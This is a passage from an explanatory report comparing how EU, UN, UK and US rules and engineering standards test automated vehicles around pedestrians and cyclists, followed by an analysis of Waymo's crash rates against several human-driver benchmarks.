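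That short delay is plausible only because the clause applies to people who were visible for at least 0.72 seconds before they entered the lane. In that time a walker covers 1 metre and a runner 2.5 metres. The runner who emerges from behind a van 2 metres from the car's path is visible for less than 0.6 seconds, so the clause does not apply to her and only the 20 km/h reduction does.

That reduction helps a walker much more than the runner. A walker who steps into view 2 metres from the car's path at 5 km/h is visible for 1.4 seconds before reaching it. After a half-second delay, a car braking at 6 m/s² slows by about 20 km/h in that time. With the runner, the car has less than a tenth of a second to brake and slows by under 2 km/h.

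A required reduction in speed is also an odd measure of safety, because it ignores how fast the car was going. A car that slows from 50 to 30 km/h before hitting a hidden pedestrian meets the requirement, yet an average adult's risk of serious injury is about 16% by Monfort and Mueller's formula. Waymo says its car in Santa Monica slowed from 17 mph to just under 6 mph, a reduction of about 18 km/h. That would fall short, although the risk by the same formula is about 3%. The clause does not state which earlier speed the reduction is measured from, so it is unclear whether slowing before anyone appears counts.

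The regulation covers the approach in more general terms, requiring the ADS to drive at safe speeds and behave in an anticipatory way around vulnerable road users, whether or not they are hidden from view. ETSC welcomed this duty but complained that the draft did not explicitly test it. The adopted text requires tests to confirm "reasonable cooperative and anticipatory behaviour" near vulnerable road users but sets no speed or distance as a pass threshold.

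### Occupants, collisions and data

The European rules also prohibit the ADS from ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside it, which rules out the policy that the Mercedes-Benz manager described in 2016. The ADS may not weigh lives by personal characteristics either.

The clause on collisions is weaker. After an accident, the ADS must aim to stop and reach a stable standstill in the safest possible place. Cruise's car was attempting much the same when it dragged the woman in San Francisco. The ADS may not resume normal driving until a check confirms that the vehicle is safe to operate, but a self-check by the system is enough. Such a check would not have protected her, because the Cruise car's software misclassified the resistance of her body as a fault in the car.

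For each collision or emergency manoeuvre, the ADS must record what happened and why, the date, the position, and the time to within one second. The list does not include what the sensors detected or how the software classified it. Investigators could not have reconstructed the Tempe crash from such a record, because the software changed its classification several times within four seconds.

### Stricter rules for cars that park themselves

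In the EU, manufacturers can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each approved driverless type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since March, is a step toward lifting that limit for automated valet parking. It leaves the 5 and 15 km/h values for other uses unchanged.

In exchange for being allowed in larger numbers, vehicles with the self-parking feature may not exceed 30 km/h (19 mph) while using it and must avoid all collisions with people who cross or stand in their path. The tests include moving objects that are hidden from view. The rule sets no limit on the person's speed, so manufacturers have to make the car drive slowly enough for the worst case they expect. A strict rule is easier to accept in a car park, where driving slowly adds little time.

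The amendment lets the manufacturer choose the smallest vulnerable road user that its feature can detect, and bases the tests on this "smallest relevant object". If that is a six-year-old, the tests do not show that the car would stop for a crawling toddler, and the approval authority would have to notice the omission.

### United Nations: a safety case instead of test speeds

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where countries agree on vehicle rules. Its Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision. It allows them only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited, which keeps them away from most bystanders. People sometimes walk on these roads anyway, as one did on the interstate in Vallejo in October 2026, so the regulation also includes a test with a crossing pedestrian. The EU uses the same test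 for driverless vehicles on motorways.

On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted rules for driverless cars on any kind of road, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a model, and each participating country is expected to bring it into its own law or explain why it cannot. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals.

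Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object by the end of January 2027.

Both texts depend on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft, notes that the draft does not set a single pass mark. Manufacturers must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and monitor their vehicles after launch. Under this approach, a manufacturer proposes the maximum pedestrian speed its cars should be able to handle, and the authority judges whether the argument holds.

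A safety case has an advantage over fixed test speeds because it has to cover the runners on the streets where the car will drive, while a fixed 5 km/h test can lead developers to build a car that stops for a dummy at that speed. But a safety case works only if the authority has the staff and data to find what the manufacturer has left out. Outsiders usually cannot read it, so they cannot check it the way they can check a car against a published number.

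Automated vehicles must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed amendment to the guidance would treat this as a general concept and have manufacturers explain how they apply it, without ranking one method above another. The amendment would not settle the dispute over Santa Monica. Waymo's attentive-driver model starts from the speed the car was already doing, while Koopman argues that a careful driver would have slowed down earlier. A manufacturer could presumably offer either comparison, and the authority would have to decide whether the approach speed needs separate evidence.

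According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group has also listed subjects that the first texts do not address, including external displays and remote assistance, and is planning further work for 2026 to 2028. Remote assistance can affect bystanders, as it did in Austin when a remote worker's mistake sent a Waymo past a school bus.

China took part in this work, and its representative told the January session that a national regulation would build on the global text with more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

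### United Kingdom: careful and competent drivers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which officials will use to decide whether a vehicle may drive itself. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with them than without them. The Act contains no test speeds.

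"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or on the phone. British law already defines careless driving as driving that falls below what is expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts apply that test to the circumstances, so a driver can break the law while driving under the speed limit. If officials read the principles the same way, they could ask whether an ADS slows down for a queue of cars outside a school.

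The aim of safer roads overall gives pedestrians less protection, because it could be met if passengers became much safer and people on foot slightly less safe. Borenstein and colleagues wanted lawmakers to require developers to show that people outside the vehicle are better off, but the Act does not separately require this. The government called for evidence on the principles in the summer of 2025 and planned to fully implement the Act in the second half of 2027.

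### United States: emergency braking, but no test for automated driving

No federal standard in the United States tests how well an ADS detects pedestrians or how fast it drives near them. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked for comments on the UN draft, partly to inform "any future domestic actions" on the safety and performance of such systems. The closest existing rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, requires automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians, on all new light vehicles. It would test a new robotaxi's emergency braking, but not its choice of speed before the emergency.

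Standard 127 is broader than the European list in some ways. The car must not touch the dummy. In the crossing tests, the car approaches at up to 60 km/h while an adult dummy walks at 5 km/h or runs at 8 km/h. A child dummy comes out from behind parked vehicles in front of a car travelling at up to 50 km/h. NHTSA repeats some of the adult tests in the dark, lit only by the car's headlights, but tests the running adult and the hidden child only in daylight.

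Even the running adult in the standard's tests moves at only 8 km/h (2.2 m/s), while an easy run is about 3.5 m/s. The standard has no bicycle test. When NHTSA issued it, the agency was still researching how to test braking for cyclists and motorcyclists.

Manufacturers may also get more time to comply. The rule's deadline is 1 September 2029, but in November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031. The change is still a proposal, although the agency's press release is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美擬延後自動緊急煞車強制令兩年 放寬車廠至2031年合規* (林, 2026), the public has 60 days to comment once the notice is published, and small manufacturers would have until September 2032.

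NHTSA wants to delay its automatic emergency braking standard because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", according to its administrator, Jonathan Morrison (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). In AAA's night tests, 2025 cars did much better than their 2019 counterparts, which suggests some progress. But AAA drove at 25 mph, and the standard's crossing tests go up to about 37 mph. A car needs almost twice the distance to stop from the higher speed, so a system that works at 25 mph may well fail at 37 mph.

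The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). The group finds the decision confusing because the same department is trying to speed up the launch of automated vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking. The argument is somewhat persuasive, although robotaxis have more sensors and computing power than the ordinary cars for which the deadline is hard to meet.

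For vehicles already on the road, NHTSA relies mainly on crash reports and recalls. Companies have filed the crash reports under its Standing General Order since 2021. In a 2026 notice, the agency asked to continue collecting the reports for another three years, with changes that it says reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information. Shorter reports could be a reasonable compromise, but they might leave out minor contacts with pedestrians, which may be the earliest sign of a fault.

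In June 2026 the Department of Transportation also proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. A brake pedal doesn't protect pedestrians when the driver's seat is empty, but without one, nobody on board, such as a test operator, could use it to correct the automated driving system.

### Engineering standards

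Engineering standards cover some of what the laws leave out, mostly by prescribing how a developer should work. ISO 26262 addresses faults, such as a broken sensor, and ranks hazards by how much care the design needs. Gu and colleagues note that avoiding collisions with pedestrians typically falls in the highest class because the injuries are so severe. A developer may split such a requirement between two components, but the components must work in different ways so that one error does not disable both.

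ISO 21448 covers systems that have no fault but still misjudge what is in front of them, such as the detector that ignores a fast skateboarder. The developer looks for conditions that could trigger a dangerous mistake, then changes the design or restricts where the car may drive. Further testing is meant to find conditions that nobody had thought of. Gu and colleagues point out that these are especially hard to find with pedestrians, because nobody can list every combination of movements. The EU regulation requires assessors to know both standards, so they affect approvals even though neither specifies a speed at which the car must stop.

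IEEE 2846, published in 2022, covers the assumptions that an automated vehicle's planning software makes about how other road users move. It lists the quantities for which a developer needs a reasonable limit, such as how fast a pedestrian may move or how hard the vehicle ahead may brake, but it does not set the limits. The shared list makes developers' assumptions easier to compare. However, a developer that assumes a hidden pedestrian moves at 1.4 m/s and one that assumes 2.8 m/s may both follow the standard, although the second developer's vehicle has to drive far more slowly past parked cars.

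The table compares what each text covers.

| Text | People it covers | Speeds | Light | Hidden pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU 2022/1426 | Pedestrians and cyclists | Car up to 60 km/h; pedestrian 5, cyclist 15 km/h | Varied, but no level set | Impact speed cut by 20 km/h |
| EU valet parking, 2026 | All road users | Car up to 30 km/h; no limit for people | Varied, but no level set | Car must avoid them |
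| UN Regulation 157 | Pedestrians on motorways | Pedestrian 5 km/h | No level set | Not covered |
| UN rules of June 2026 | Road users in general | Manufacturer's safety case | Manufacturer's safety case | Manufacturer's safety case |
| UK Act 2024 | Road users in general | None | None | Left to the safety principles |
| US Standard 127 | Pedestrians, including a child | Car up to 60 km/h when people cross; walker 5, runner 8 km/h | Daylight, and darkness for some tests | Child, in daylight, car up to 50 km/h |
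| IEEE 2846 | Vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists | Developer chooses | None | Developer chooses the assumed speed |
| ISO 21448 | Anyone the system may endanger | None | Developer analyses it | Developer analyses it |

### Runners, cyclists, children and the dark

The fastest person on foot in any of the fixed tests for road driving moves at 8 km/h, so no regulator requires a car to show that it stops for an ordinary runner. In Europe, a cyclist riding at 20 km/h is faster than the one in the test, and the United States has no test for cyclists. The European test does require a car travelling at 60 km/h to brake for a crossing cyclist, which shows that regulators consider this practicable.

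The American standard includes a child who comes out from behind parked vehicles, while the European test list for driverless cars lets the authority choose the dummy. European authorities must test in different conditions within the limits that the manufacturer declares. They can test at night, but the regulation sets no light level. For conditions they don't test, the manufacturer only has to satisfy them with documents.

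Neither list combines these difficulties. A child who runs out from behind a van at dusk is hard to detect, visible only briefly and faster than the dummy, and no test in the table covers this case. The lists also omit reflective clothing, although reflective strips caused trouble in Kidd and Spivey's tests. A regulator could add a reflective clothing test cheaply, since the dummy, the track and the pass mark already exist.

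## Do automated vehicles injure fewer pedestrians and cyclists than human drivers?

Traffic crashes in the United States killed 7,318 pedestrians in 2023 and injured another 68,244, according to federal figures. Pedestrian deaths had risen by 55% in ten years, and their share of all road deaths had grown from 14.5% to 17.9%. More than 1,000 cyclists also die on US roads each year, and worldwide, vulnerable road users account for more than half of road deaths. Humans were driving in nearly all of these crashes. An AV may still injure fewer people than the drivers it replaces, even if no regulator has tested it with a running child.

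Answering this question requires a human benchmark (the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads) and the AV fleet's mileage, which US companies do not have to publish. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and has the only large public record, which has grown quickly.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 82% fewer with cyclists. By the end of March 2026 the fleet had driven more than 220 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 93% and 84%.

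The newest release on Waymo's data page covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026 in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 predicted by the benchmark, and 9 with cyclists, compared with 65. That is one pedestrian injury crash every 39 million miles, rather than the predicted one every 3 million.

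### How Waymo builds its benchmark

The 7 is a count, but the 93 is an estimate based on police records of crashes in the counties where Waymo's cars operate. Waymo's researchers include only crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways, and divide by the miles people drove on those streets.

These comparisons count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. An AV fleet's record counts its crashes against only its own miles, so the human benchmark has to be calculated the same way. The two methods give the same result when one car hits one pedestrian.

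Next they adjust for where the driving happens. Suppose human drivers have four pedestrian injury crashes per 10 million miles in a city centre and one in the suburbs. If people do a fifth of their driving in the centre, the city's average is 1.6. If a robotaxi fleet does four-fifths of its driving in the centre, the fairer benchmark is 3.4, the rate human drivers would average with that mix.

The last adjustment is for crashes that are not reported to the police. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo treats every 68 injury crashes in police records as 100. Waymo acknowledges that this national estimate may not fit its cities. It may not fit pedestrian crashes either, since drivers may report those more or less often than collisions between cars.

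For its own cars, Waymo counts every crash in its federal reports with an alleged injury, regardless of fault. This includes a pedestrian who walks into the side of a stationary Waymo and breaks a wrist. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was in a legal parking space, because police records would not list a human-driven car in those situations. A cyclist who swerves around a car and falls without touching it is therefore not counted, whether the car is a Waymo or driven by a human.

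### The insurers' count

In an outside check for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026, *Rise of the machines*) read the federal reports of 736 AV crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of these crashes to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They compared those crashes with human crashes in police records, so they did not have to estimate how many crashes human drivers fail to report.

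Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The results for pedestrians and cyclists were inconclusive because the confidence intervals included both lower and higher rates than those of human drivers. Waymo had one crash with a pedestrian, a rate 76% below the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 97% lower to 69% higher. It had three with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human rate, with an interval from 62% lower to nearly four times the human rate.

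The expected counts explain why these intervals are so wide. If a fleet should have λ crashes of some kind at the human rate, the chance that it has none by luck alone is

e^(−λ)

At the rates that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers would be expected to have 4.2 crashes with pedestrians and 2.5 with cyclists in 50 million miles. Over that distance, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about an 8% chance of at most one pedestrian crash. It would also have about an 8% chance of no cyclist crashes, so even having none would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

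### Three benchmarks for the same crashes

Waymo's newest release covers more than five times as many miles, so the choice of benchmark is now a bigger concern than luck. Human drivers have one police-reported pedestrian crash every 12 million miles in Teoh and colleagues' benchmark, and one injury crash every 3 million in Waymo's.

The table compares Waymo's newest counts with both benchmarks, and with Waymo's benchmark without the correction for unreported crashes. Waymo marks its reductions as statistically significant but gives no separate intervals for pedestrians or cyclists. The 95% ranges in the table use the standard formula for small counts and ignore uncertainty in the benchmarks, so they are somewhat too narrow.

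| Human benchmark | Pedestrian crashes expected | Waymo, with 7 | Cyclist crashes expected | Waymo, with 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's | 93 | 93% fewer (84% to 97%) | 65 | 86% fewer (74% to 94%) |
| Waymo's, uncorrected | 63 | 89% fewer (77% to 96%) | 44 | 80% fewer (61% to 91%) |
| Teoh and colleagues' | 23 | 69% fewer (37% to 88%) | 14 | 34% fewer (70% fewer to 25% more) |

The last row is a rough check because the cities and years do not match exactly. It also probably makes Waymo look worse than it should. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, so their San Francisco includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while most of Waymo's driving there during their study was in the dense city itself. For injury crashes of all kinds, Waymo's San Francisco benchmark is 6.71 per million miles and theirs is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of only about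 1.5, and location probably explains most of the rest.

*Baseline vulnerable road user injury risk* (Campolettano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) analysed 500 million miles of human driving in dense US cities, recorded by the dashcam company Nexar, and found 335 crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark implies 0.58 pedestrian and cyclist injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues' rates imply 0.13. The dashcam figure should be the highest, because cameras record minor collisions that never reach the police, and some of the 335 crashes may have injured nobody. Still, it suggests that Waymo's benchmark is about right for busy city streets. Researchers from Waymo and Nexar wrote the study together. *Refinements in Benchmarking for Vulnerable Road User Collisions* (Campolettano, Scanlon and Kusano, 2026) compared dashcam and police benchmarks for New York City.

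The pedestrian result therefore holds even against an unfavourable benchmark, while the cyclist result depends on a benchmark that reflects dense streets. Teoh and colleagues give another reason for caution about cyclists. Across all companies, they found five crashes with cyclists serious enough to report. The AV was the striking vehicle in one of them, but it was, or may have been, the main contributor in three.

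An AV can injure a cyclist without driving into them, for instance when a passenger opens a door into a bike lane. A San Francisco cyclist has sued over a crash of this kind, alleging that a Waymo's door hit them and that a second Waymo then struck them (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*).

### Can outsiders trust Waymo's numbers?

Zipper, who writes about transport for Bloomberg, interviewed several researchers who were not ready to accept Waymo's conclusions. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. Outsiders can download Waymo's mileage and benchmark for each area, and the identifier of each federal crash report it counts. Carol Flannagan, who studies crash data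 at the same university, says in Waymo's announcement that the results are consistent across cities and that Waymo took the difficulties of comparison seriously in its methods.

Liu's complaint was stronger before July 2026, when the insurers' study by Teoh and colleagues appeared. They chose their own benchmark and classified the crashes themselves, although Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo's researchers. They still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which nobody outside the company can fully check. Only a very large error in the mileage would change the pedestrian result. If Waymo had driven only half the miles it reports, the benchmark would still predict about 46 pedestrian injury crashes, and Waymo's cars had 7.

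Missy Cummings objects that remote staff help the cars and that companies disclose too little about how. Waymo points to an outside audit that found its remote assistance follows industry standards. The crash rate covers the cars and remote staff together, which is how pedestrians encounter them. If a company later assigned fewer staff to each car, the old rate might not apply.

Software changes raise a similar problem. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because a fleet can become dangerous overnight. The school-bus recall shows that an update can introduce a fault. Between March and June 2026, Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles. If an update had made it as dangerous to pedestrians as the human benchmark, it would have had about 17 pedestrian injury crashes in those months instead of the one or two its average implies, a change that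 would have been obvious. If the update had only doubled its risk, it would have had two or three, too few to distinguish from chance.

### Empty cars

Around half of Waymo's mileage in California has no passenger on board. Koopman estimates that an ordinary taxi carries 1.5 people on average, counting the driver, while a robotaxi that is empty half the time and otherwise has one passenger averages 0.5. He would therefore expect a robotaxi to cause a third as much harm to occupants even if it drove no better. The insurers' data are consistent with this. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, and 81% of the crashes with empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was on board.

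This criticism weakens Waymo's overall injury figure but has little bearing on the figures for pedestrians and cyclists, since an empty car injures them as badly as an occupied one. Waymo also replies that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is in the car, have fallen by a similar proportion.

Empty miles expose people on the street to a car that is carrying nobody. If half of Waymo's miles everywhere were empty, its rate of pedestrian injury crashes per mile with a passenger would be 85% lower than the benchmark's rate for all miles, compared with 93% lower when all of Waymo's miles are counted. For cyclists, the rate would be 72% lower. Human taxis also drive empty between fares, so a comparison with them would be more favourable to Waymo.

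### Streets, hours and cautious people

Liu also told Zipper that Waymo had driven mostly on city streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Excluding freeways from the benchmark only partly corrects for this, because the benchmark still includes large, fast suburban roads. Among the crashes that Teoh and colleagues compared, 48% of Waymo's and 8% of the human drivers' happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, though about a quarter of the human crashes had no recorded limit. Impacts are less severe on slower streets, but those streets often have more people on foot, so driving mostly on them could raise or lower the number of pedestrian injuries.

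The time of day may bias the comparison against Waymo. Crash rates are higher late at night, and Waymo cannot adjust for this because the data on human mileage are annual averages. In the insurers' study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human drivers'. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night, the human crash rate used as their benchmark is too low. These cities get very little snow, so the comparison does not show how the cars would do in a northern winter.

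The benchmark also doesn't account for how people behave around the cars. Part of the drop in injuries may come from the extra caution that Nordhoff and colleagues' interviewees described, and could shrink if that caution wears off. Injury counts also omit walkers who give up on crossing and runners who jump back in time. Human drivers deter walkers and cause near misses too, but there are no comparable counts of these events for automated vehicles and human drivers, so nobody can tell which is worse.

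Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate alone does not make an AV safe, because the human benchmark is an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. A city can use the comparison to judge whether replacing its present mix of drivers with robotaxis would make its streets safer, but not whether careful drivers would do better than the robotaxis. Waymo says it cannot build a benchmark of always-attentive drivers from crash records because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively.

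### Deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison of deaths because it has driven too few miles for one. Zipper quotes a simple calculation by Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death, so Waymo's rate was higher than average.

That comparison is weak evidence, because a fleet with the average death rate would have 1.6 deaths on average over Waymo's mileage, and would have two or more almost half the time. The calculation also counts deaths inconsistently. Raifman assigns Waymo the whole death from the San Francisco crash of January 2025, which involved a line of vehicles, while the national rate divides all deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles.

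Pedestrian deaths are rarer still. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and 7,318 pedestrians died in 2023, or about one per 440 million miles. At that rate, the expected number of deaths in Waymo's 271 million miles is 0.6. The rate on city streets is probably higher than the national average, but the expected number is still too small to test for a difference.

A fleet with no pedestrian deaths would need to drive about 1.6 billion miles to show at the 95% level that it kills fewer pedestrians than the national average. With one death, it would need about 2.4 billion. Waymo already has one death to count, because these comparisons ignore fault and so include the man in Dallas whom an SUV threw towards a Waymo car. Koopman's estimate for all road deaths is similar, at around 2 billion miles.

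For now, the argument that Waymo saves pedestrians' lives rests on its injury record. The inference is reasonable, because a fleet that hits far fewer people will probably kill fewer, but it would fail if the remaining collisions were unusually severe.

### City totals and extra driving

Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports that injury totals have not fallen in cities with robotaxis, though a drop might be expected if the vehicles injure so few people. San Francisco counted 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, and Phoenix had 80 pedestrian deaths in 2019 and 109 in 2023. Streetsblog calls the San Francisco change a rise of 2.6%, but its own counts give 0.4%.

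Citywide casualty totals cannot answer the question because robotaxis do so little of the driving. From 2021 to 2023, Waymo drove 7.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, while people drove about 75 billion on surface streets in the urban area, by the insurers' figures. That is about one mile in 10,000, too few to have caused or prevented the rise in pedestrian deaths. In the San Francisco area in 2024, the share was about one mile in 800.

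Streetsblog's figures still help correct the idea that AVs are already making whole cities safer. The total number of people hurt also depends on how much driving there is. Koopman argues that countries should judge road safety by deaths per person rather than per mile, and Zipper expects robotaxis to increase driving because people like riding in them.

The net effect of robotaxis on crashes depends on how much human driving they replace. Waymo replies that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes, but that test doesn't measure how much human driving is replaced. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about a thirteenth of the benchmark's risk of a pedestrian injury crash per mile, so they could drive up to about 13 miles for each human-driven mile they replace before pedestrians were worse off. But a ride that replaces a walk or a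 bus trip takes almost no human driving off the road, so it adds a little risk no matter how well the car drives.

### Cruise, Zoox, Tesla and Apollo Go

Waymo's result does not apply to other companies' cars, which have different sensors and software. Waymo had driven about half of all automated miles in the United States by May 2025, according to an industry estimate quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The other companies do not publish their mileage, so it is impossible to know how often their cars crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

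The insurers' researchers found 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox. Human drivers in the same study had about four per million miles, so whether Zoox's 10 crashes are a good record depends on how many miles its vehicles drove.

An early comparison suggests that crash rates differ between companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used mileage that Waymo and Cruise reported to California regulators and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's. It covered only about 1 million Waymo miles and 750,000 Cruise miles, and it counted all crashes, not just those with pedestrians. Cruise has since closed, so its cars will add no more data.

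In January 2026, when Tesla and Zoox had driverless services in only a few places, a spokesman for the insurers' institute told Zipper that there was not enough data on either company to draw conclusions. The institute's July study did not change that.

Researchers without mileage data can still compare what share of a fleet's crashes are of each type. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files federal reports. By Waymo's figures, pedestrian crashes make up about 9% of human drivers' injury crashes and 4% of its own. But a company's share can be low either because its cars hit fewer pedestrians or because they have more crashes of other kinds, so this method cannot show whether Zoox or Tesla is safer than a human driver.

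Federal totals for all companies combined are not enough to answer this question. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that incidents fell from 9.4 per million automated miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, but some of the fall may be because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor contacts in June 2025.

Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, operates mainly in Chinese cities, outside the American reporting system. None of these comparisons includes its cars, so they don't show whether it injures more or fewer pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities.
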